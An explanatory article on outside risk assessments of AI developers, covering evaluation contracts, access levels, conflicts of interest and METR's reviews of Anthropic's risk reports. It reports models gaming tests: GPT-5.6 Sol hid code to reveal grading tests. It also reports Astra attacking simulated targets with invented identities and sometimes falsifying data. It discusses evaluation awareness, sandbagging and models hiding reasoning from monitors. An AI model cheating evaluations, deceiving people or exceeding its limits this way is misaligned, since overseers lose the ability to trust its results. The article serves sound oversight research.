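# Third-party risk assessments of AI developers: how they work, who accepts them and what would make them credible

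## What an outside risk assessment is

In a third-party risk assessment, people outside an AI developer judge how dangerous its systems are and how well it manages the danger. The depth of the work varies widely. An outside group may spend a few weeks testing one model before its public release, criticise the reasoning in the company's own safety report, or spend months inside the company with access to its internal records. Other industries have long had equivalents, such as outside accountants who check company accounts and independent laboratories that test electrical goods. In AI the practice began in 2023, and its terms still vary between contracts.

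The developer is the company that trains the model. A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, trains models near the limit of current ability. The assessor is the outside person or organisation that judges the developer's models, practices or claims. One of the earliest is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. Governments run testing bodies, such as the AI Security Institute in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US, and can write rules that require developers to admit assessors. The public carries much of the risk and usually sees only what the developer and the assessor publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds business customers, investors and insurers to the audience for assessments, since each has to decide how far to trust a system that it cannot inspect.

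### Why public information falls short

Anyone can try a released model and read its system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe tests and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues think this is worth doing but rarely enough, and they expect private information to matter more over time. Developers keep some dangerous systems for internal use or offer them only to chosen customers. Developers also withhold details that criminals could exploit, including parts of their work on chemical and biological weapons. As products come to combine several interacting models, it becomes harder to tell from the final answer what produced it. A capable model may also perform below its real ability during a test, and a tester with only the public interface has few ways to notice.

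The public record is also patchy, because much of it depends on what developers choose to publish. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes two cases from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information on safety testing, despite having promised the Biden White House that it would report on significant new models. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1.

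Developers have a point when they say they cannot publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's remedy is to show this information to outside evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else. But the secrets evaluators need to judge risk can also be a company's most valuable ones. This has led to disputes and redactions (the removal of confidential material from an assessor's report), according to a person familiar with past dealings cited in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

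A case from November 2026 shows how much an assessment's conclusions can depend on private data. METR had studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, pointed out that the scores of public models alone fit one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. That explanation no longer fits when the scores of unreleased models are added.

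### Evaluation, review and audit

People in the field use these three words loosely. To see how their meanings differ, suppose a developer claims, "This model cannot help a novice make a pathogen."

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To evaluate the claim, assessors need access to the model. They might write questions about the laboratory steps at which beginners usually fail, put them to the model and ask biologists to score the answers. With more time, they could give two groups of novices the same laboratory task and let only one group use the model. They would also try to bypass the safeguards, since a model that refuses a blunt request may answer an indirect one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the developers' industry body, adds that testing a version with limited safety training may help show the underlying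 ability. An evaluation produces new information, such as a score, but the result applies only to the version tested, and a low score may reflect unskilled testing as easily as a harmless model.

A review is an assessor's judgement of the developer's own evidence and arguments. The reviewers would start from the developer's file on the pathogen claim and look for gaps. They would ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make one or only a general knowledge of microbiology, whether the developer treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, and whether it assumed that attackers would give up early. The Frontier Model Forum lists faults of this kind, and suggests that assessors re-run tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold. A review can expose a bad inference that further testing would miss. But a reviewer who only reads about a safeguard,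 and has no access to the system, cannot tell whether the safeguard works.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example. A risk report is a developer's own account of the dangers its models pose and why it thinks those dangers are acceptable. METR read a private version of Anthropic's report and other non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

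An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, with access to non-public information. To audit the pathogen claim, an auditor first needs a standard, which might be a law, or a rule in the developer's own policy that biologists must test every new model with its safeguards off before staff may use it. The auditor would then ask for test logs and decision records, interview the people who signed off, repeat a sample of the tests, and confirm that the model in the logs is the one customers now use. An audit and an evaluation can reach different results. A developer that skipped the biologists' tests fails the audit even if the model turns out to be harmless, and a developer may pass an audit that means little because the standard is weak.

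Some writers define these terms differently. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or a company, "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, and "audit" for work that does both. They wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist, but in the same paper they counted an earlier METR review of Anthropic among the first audits at the lowest of their four proposed grades of assurance.

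### Shlegeris's distinctions

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between assessors who produce facts, by attacking a safeguard or measuring what a model can do, and assessors who judge the risk by analysing evidence produced mostly by others. He doubts that one organisation needs to do both. The two jobs require different skills, and he suspects that in the most dangerous period outsiders will produce only a small share of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest. He finds it odd that papers on the subject, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, don't separate the two.

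One reason to join them is that an analyst who can't check any of the company's facts has to take them all on trust. The stricter grades of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose are meant to reduce the need for that trust. Shlegeris's point about skills can still hold, though, because Brundage and colleagues' design also lets a lead auditor give specialised testing to subcontractors.

Assessments also differ in how much of the reasoning a reader can follow. On the pathogen claim, one assessor might publish the number of novices, the task and the results. Another might look at the same data in confidence and publish only a verdict, in effect "based on private facts, things look ok". Shlegeris calls this second practice "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean the term as a criticism and expects to replace it. It applies when the conclusion relies on facts left out of the report,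 but not when those facts are stated plainly, even if readers can't check them. The practice lets a company show an outsider what it would never publish, but readers then have to trust the assessor's judgement as well as the assessor's honesty. In his scheme, assessors who test for dangerous abilities also withhold some of the evidence behind their own findings.

An assessor must also choose whether to assess present risk or readiness for later risk. A report on present risk can be well founded but of little use, since the risks may stay negligible until shortly before they become severe. A report on readiness depends on contentious assumptions about what future systems will do and how they might cause harm.

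Comparable results put pressure on the developers that do worst. They also give companies more reason to withhold private information, so an assessor who mainly wants to tell the public how large the overall risk is may prefer results that can't be ranked. An assessor who does rank developers has to decide how to score one that withholds information. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between developers in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

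Shlegeris classified thirteen kinds of project, some of them only proposals, by these and related distinctions, and the table shows five of them. Penetration testers try to break into a company's systems with its permission, and SaferAI is an organisation that rates how developers manage risk.

| Project | Main activity | Relies on company facts left unstated | Looks at | Comparison between developers |
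|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK institute | Produces facts | No | Present risk | Easy |
| Security penetration tests | Produces facts | Yes | Present risk | Hard |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Analyses evidence | Yes | Present risk | Hard |
| METR's joint assessment of four developers | Both | Slightly | Present risk | Very hard, by design |
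| SaferAI's ratings | Analyses evidence | No | Readiness | Easy |

In the full classification, no existing project used non-public information from companies to judge readiness. The two entries that would do so were proposals. Assessors who had seen a company's confidential information had used it to judge current risk.

### One model or a whole company

Much of the early work assessed a single model shortly before release. That approach suits cars and toys, where the main danger is to the person using the product. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful model can do harm before any customer has used it. Thieves may steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Employees may secretly misuse it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may pursue goals that nobody intended while working on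 the company's own systems. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use, and it does little to prevent theft. Even if a company withdraws a model from the public or stops using it internally, the stored weights remain worth stealing.

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

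Brundage and colleagues give a broader argument for assessing the company as a whole. They use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part as if it settled the risk of the whole. An assessor of the pathogen claim could make this error in several ways, each time drawing a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct test result. The public model may be safe while a special customer has a version with fewer safeguards. An engineer may loosen a filter or connect a new search tool a month after the test. A model that refuses every question in a chat window may still help when a larger program splits the task into steps that look harmless. Or the public product may resist every attack while the weights are on a poorly defended server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

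To avoid such errors, an assessor has to examine the company's other models, its computing hardware and how that hardware is used, and how its staff make decisions about safety. This costs more and requires much deeper access, and Brundage and colleagues concede that it is hard to achieve. Pre-release testing still matters, because anyone who judges a whole company needs to know what its models can do. METR called such testing likely necessary, though insufficient on its own. In its 2026 joint assessment, METR assessed the company as a whole and planned to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of waiting for releases.

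### The first trials, 2023 and 2024

Outside assessment of frontier models began with informal trials. In early 2023 ARC Evals, then a team within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI supplied several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and it did not let the team fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks). The final version could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that reliably judging its risky abilities would require further experiments on that version. The team took the name METR in December 2023, when it became a separate nonprofit, according to METR's *Updates*.

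In 2024 METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because some people had mistaken these trials for audits. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to inform the decision to release the models, and it lacked the access that a proper evaluation requires.

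Some safety researchers also complained that year that developers hardly used outside evaluators. METR appeared to have had no special access to models since the first half of 2023, though many people assumed it routinely saw them before release. The only recent example of a developer sharing a model with a specialist evaluator before release was Google DeepMind's minimal sharing with the UK institute. Developers did use outside red-teamers, experts who each spent perhaps ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, but the critics did not think this could replace test suites that had taken specialists thousands of hours to build. METR's own record supports the critics. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no model evaluations between March 2023 and August 2024, after which entries appear every few months.

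Although tests became more frequent, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only the access of ordinary users as of December 2025, and that their one-off results became outdated as companies updated their systems. By late November 2026, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and near-staff access at Anthropic, Reuters reported. OpenAI had also signed agreements with four outside assessors by then, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

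## Tests of a single model before release

A pre-release test evaluates one model in the days or weeks before the public can use it. The 2023 trials were informal, but by 2026 the tests followed a fairly regular order, from contract to published report. Each contract still set its own terms, and no law required the tests.

### From contract to publication

The developer and the evaluator first agree on a contract that settles who pays, what the evaluator must keep secret and whether the developer can block publication. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, has published its rules. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and its public reports state which arrangement applies. It accepts no payment that depends on the result. Companies may not train their models on its questions, because a model that had learned the answers would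 score well without having the ability being tested.

The developer then gives the evaluator access, usually through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model on the company's servers. SecureBio asks for one version as close as possible to the one customers will use and another without safety filters or safety training.

Testing takes place over a fixed period. SecureBio (2026) had access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the company's filter for biological content switched off. It ran four sets of written questions, including 322 on practical virology, and gave the model computer tasks such as designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the model to assess its knowledge and find out which requests it would refuse. GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on the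 virology questions. The results on one long protein-design task were harder to interpret because the model often refused to do it. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the refusals.

After the tests, the evaluator sends a draft report to the developer, whose staff check it for trade secrets and other confidential material. Under SecureBio's rules, a company can't remove a result for being unflattering, and SecureBio states whether any redaction affects the conclusions. SecureBio also withholds some material on its own initiative when publishing it could help someone cause harm.

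Developers usually summarise the findings in the system card. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement, so readers don't have to rely on the developer's selection. Not every evaluator does this, and system cards can give little detail about how a tester reached a result, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. OpenAI supplied:

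- the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, both through the API
- the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers
- a guide for outside assessors to Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as a coding agent
- updated answers to key questions from METR's earlier joint assessment of four developers.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a railfree model as one with no filters around it and no learned tendency to refuse requests. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company and gave it scores from other tests.

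METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of task a model can complete. The length is the time a person would need, and the model itself may be much faster. METR runs the model on a set of software tasks, some short and some very long, and records which it completes. Success becomes rarer as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In simplified form the curve is:

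P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.

The measurement failed because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

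The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten 30-hour tasks, solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, which points to a horizon below 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is well above 30 hours. If the evaluator excludes the attempts with cheating, the rate is 67%, but it is based on only six attempts.

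METR calculated the real estimate in all of these ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR leaves out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the work without cheating, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do.

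METR did not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, so the outside assessment depended partly on the developer's own data.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. Both sides informally understood that they would check only for confidential material. METR says that it changed no conclusion and did not soften its tone as a result, and that it could freely publish any part that depended only on information now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on private information, so METR told readers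 not to treat the test as robust formal oversight. Readers of a reassuring report under such terms can't be sure that an alarming one would also have been published. METR still called the test an excellent step forward and saw value in trying out methods before the two sides took on the friction of formal oversight.

### How the set-up changes the score

OpenAI had published advice on these problems in May, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The playbook describes a milder case, METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the estimated time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such corrections openly and to check whether the model refused tasks, had seen the answers in training, was given impossible tasks or deliberately did badly.

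Much of the advice concerns the harness, the software that gives a model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry failed steps. A model in a poor harness may fail a long task that it would finish in a better one, leading the evaluator to underestimate the model. Results also depend on the budget, the amount of text the model can process. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in tests on simulated computer networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI says evaluators should describe a result like this as a lower bound on what the model can do.

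The best set-up depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. An evaluator who wants to know the worst a model could do should use the strongest harness available. An evaluator who wants to compare models should keep the harness and budget constant, as METR does for time horizons, even if some models then perform below their best.

OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' abilities to run at least one baseline in Codex. A stronger harness usually makes a model look more dangerous, so the request works somewhat against OpenAI's interests, even if it might look like the company is steering its evaluators. Evaluators need time to run this baseline, and the developer decides how much they get.

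### Four business days with Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under OpenAI's safety framework. With the right tools, a model at this level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities before release. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, SecureBio said OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit, then received only four business days, or six calendar days. That was two calendar days fewer than it had for GPT-5.5 in April, although Astra was the more capable model. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

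Other evaluators were in a similar position. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra, but could both run tests at high volume and read the chain of thought on only two of those days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice, and he expects the problem to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power and thinks only legal requirements would change it.

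A short testing window limits which questions an evaluator can answer before release. SecureBio, for example, measured GPT-5.6 Sol's biological knowledge before OpenAI gave the model to a limited group of trusted organisations, but tested its biology safeguards only afterwards. In those later tests, the model refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

### What AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose

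Members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, wrote AEF-1 as a set of minimum conditions for independent tests. An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), points to METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit research group, as early adopters. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 complete a checklist about the conditions of the test and their conflicts of interest. As SecureBio applies the standard, a public report should cover:

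- which versions of the model the evaluator could use, for how long, and whether the access was enough to support the conclusions
- who paid for the work, and any other conflicts of interest
- which tests the evaluator ran, with what tools and settings, and what the results were
- whether the evaluator withheld anything, and whether the omissions affect the conclusions.

The evaluator must also keep control of the methods, the analysis and the text. These rules let a reader see when an evaluator had too little time, though they don't give the evaluator more. The public knows about the four days with Astra because SecureBio disclosed them.

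In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the checklist's section on conflicts of interest. It covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but misses someone who left the company last month, recently finished a consulting contract there or is waiting for a job offer. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

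Bak-Coleman finds a similar gap in how AEF-1 treats competitors. The standard bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a rival from doing so. If a rival owned shares in the evaluator, the evaluator would have to disclose this but could still do the evaluation. An evaluator may also be lenient with a company in the hope of being invited to test its next model, and Bak-Coleman doubts that the standard can deal with this.

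AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator could read as covering a recent job, but a specific question would be harder to overlook. METR's own disclosures go somewhat beyond the checklist. It has said that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with developers, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with developers' employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators with the right expertise will probably have encountered company staff during their careers. This is a good reason not to exclude everyone with a past connection, but it doesn't explain why the checklist omits those connections.

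### Government testers

Government testers don't depend on developers for money. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's technology department. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first agreements with developers in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

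The work includes ordinary security research. In September 2025 OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety groups would test Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new test by AISI, based on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software projects. AISI gave Astra a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the network and tools, so Astra could not damage anything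 real.

In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet. It wrote malicious code for a software project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

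OpenAI's own test of a related risk was more reassuring. OpenAI placed a tempting but forbidden shortcut near some very difficult hacking problems, and Astra never attacked it. The company warned that this didn't prove the model would respect limits elsewhere, and AISI's test showed that the warning was justified. Outsiders who choose their own scenarios can find behaviour that the developer's scenarios miss, even when both are looking for much the same fault.

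Governments also know things that private assessors don't. Outside testing helps most in specialised or classified areas where companies lack data or expertise, according to the Frontier Model Forum. An official with security clearance could tell whether a model's detailed answer about nuclear weapons was right, which a private evaluator without classified knowledge could not. The official could also compare the model's hacking skills with what intelligence agencies know about real attackers.

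But governments can't publish much of this work. A public report may have to omit the questions, the answers and the reason an answer is dangerous, leaving readers with little more than the conclusion. AISI publishes some of its cyber tests in detail, and it belongs to an international network of government institutes that is trying to agree on common practices. The network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026 (AISI, 2026). The guidance covers what to publish and what to withhold.

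### Levels of access and their security risks

An evaluator can learn more about a model with deeper access to it, more information from the developer and more time to test it. Researchers have proposed three levels of access, which they think match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers.

At the lowest level, AL1, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers (black-box access) and receives minimal information about the model. At AL2, the evaluator also gets a partial view of the model's workings (grey-box access) and substantial information. They might read the chain of thought or fine-tune the model. At AL3, the evaluator can access the weights and the activity inside the model (white-box access) and receives comprehensive information.

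Suppose a model gives a bad answer to a question about growing a virus. With AL1 the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is holding it back. With AL2 the evaluator could look in the chain of thought for a decision to hold back, or train the model to stop refusing and ask again. With AL3 the evaluator could also study the model's internal activity for signs of knowledge that never appears in its text.

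Access can differ between evaluators of the same model. METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, but Apollo Research could not. When Apollo later tested Astra, it therefore had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5.

Developers have real security reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. If an evaluator holds a copy of the weights, thieves have a second place to steal them from. A version of the model without safeguards is dangerous because it will help with requests that the public version refuses. An evaluator's employee might copy confidential material, or an attacker might get into the developer's systems through the evaluator's account.

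*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) argues that these risks call for several layers of protection but do not justify limiting evaluators to black-box access. It recommends controlled but substantial access to a model's internals and the history of its training data, with safeguards against insiders, cyberattacks and weak procedures. It notes that nuclear power has recognised international guidelines and national regulators to coordinate safety, while AI has only begun to develop accepted standards for safe outside evaluation. One practical answer is for evaluators to work on the developer's own secure machines so that the weights never leave the company, although evaluators then depend on the developer for equipment as well as permission.

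Evaluators also have to protect their test questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. SecureBio keeps one set of questions entirely private and checks whether models do better on the questions others have seen. It gives companies only overall scores so that they can't target individual tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

More time and deeper access would help evaluators find out what a model does during a test. It is harder to know whether the model would do the same elsewhere, because a model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than usual or hide what it can do.

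Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately fail a test. The test scenario indicated that a high score might lead the model's developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its behaviour gave little sign of deliberate failure. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the samples from a comparison without the threat. OpenAI presents the case as a good example of reporting because readers learn both the reassuring result and the reason for caution.

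In Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not take this as substantial evidence that Astra was better aligned. The testing period was short, and a model that often recognizes possible tests may be behaving well for that reason.

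The same uncertainty can make a bad result less alarming. Astra often considered that AISI's hacking exercise might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly judges to be fake, AISI's findings are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But AISI pointed out that in real incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking forbidden actions.

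OpenAI has responded in part by making its tests more like ordinary work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, kept each conversation as it was and had the new model write the next step. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, well below the rates Apollo found. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

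This strengthens the comparison between the models, but the method detects only suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. AISI's results suggest that the length of tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluation awareness undermines the assessments that European and Californian rules call for, and argues for deeper access to models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more positive about what tests can still establish. He told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat in pursuit of any goal far beyond the task at hand, though he also thinks it is very difficult to draw conclusions outside the settings tested.

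METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment of misconduct were fairly obvious, and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company. This suggested that the monitoring would also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't distinguish this from real improvement. METR says that telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not provide.

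Timing also limits what a pre-release test can show, because the test often comes after staff have started to use the model and before the product changes again. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to the system card about Dots, always-on agents that run on the model. A test of Astra in August could show what the model could do, but not how it would behave in a product that works continuously for its user.

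OpenAI has responded by adding checks before and after release. It now requires alignment tests before staff can use a model like Astra, and restricts internal use at first. After release, it monitors all customer sessions in which Astra uses tools. This monitoring covers both the model's chain of thought and its actions. OpenAI has said that if later models continue to become harder to monitor at the same rate, it would probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

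## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk, and METR checked the evidence and reasoning but ran few new tests. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but its objections to Anthropic's reasoning became more serious.

### The pilot review of 2025

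Anthropic wrote the first report as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and concludes that the risk from the models Anthropic had released by summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible.

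In its argument, Anthropic first described nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model planting hidden flaws in code, poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company. It then made three general claims about Claude Opus 4 that, if true, would make all nine less likely: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

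METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what the reviewers saw. Work began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft. The team also received a critique of the draft by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its danger threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also let METR ask Apollo Research what Apollo had noticed when testing an early version of the model.

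Some of the private evidence concerned "effective compute", an estimate of how much computing power a model's performance would have required if algorithms had not improved. Anthropic argued in part that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, so readers needed some idea of how much the company had scaled up. METR saw the estimates and some of the method behind them but could not directly verify them.

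### The assurance checklist

METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions on which its own judgement would depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. Among the assumptions were that:

- Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal an ability relevant to the danger thresholds
- nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests at any point in training, and monitoring should have caught it if it had
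- staff had no special tools or settings that made the model more capable than the version METR could use
- training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or cheating in its chain of thought.

A company can sincerely say that it takes safety seriously even when one of the statements on the checklist is false. The checklist commits the company to specific claims that others may be able to contradict. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the official answers for the same reason. The public can read the questions but not the answers.

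Anthropic first replied to the item about the chain of thought by saying that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. METR attributed the error to miscommunication inside the company.

The correction mattered because such pressure can teach a model to leave misbehavior out of its reasoning. If training lowers a model's score whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating or may only stop mentioning it, and its reasoning will look equally clean either way. Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning relied partly on the absence of suspicious thoughts, so evidence of this pressure weakened the claim.

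METR wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the checklist. One interview is a weak check, given that Anthropic had already unintentionally got one important answer wrong. METR also asked whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic said it had received no reports of violations related to sabotage risk, and METR had to rely on that statement.

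METR acknowledged this weakness when it announced the review. It had assumed good faith on many points, and it said its current practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the process. Detailed questions can expose an honest mistake, as they did here, but a company that wanted to deceive reviewers could prepare consistent false answers.

### What METR disputed in the pilot

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to affect the conclusion. A significant issue cast real doubt on a claim but did not change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably have overturned it. METR found no critical issues and agreed that the risk was low.

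METR's main disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that a model with a hidden motive would need to plan how to conceal it, and that this planning would show up in its reasoning. METR replied that training could teach a model to avoid revealing a bad goal, or to behave well when a situation looks like a test, without the model ever writing a plan to do so. METR thought this unlikely in Opus 4 because the model's abilities were limited, but that reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

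METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and without any, models of that time might conceivably have managed it.

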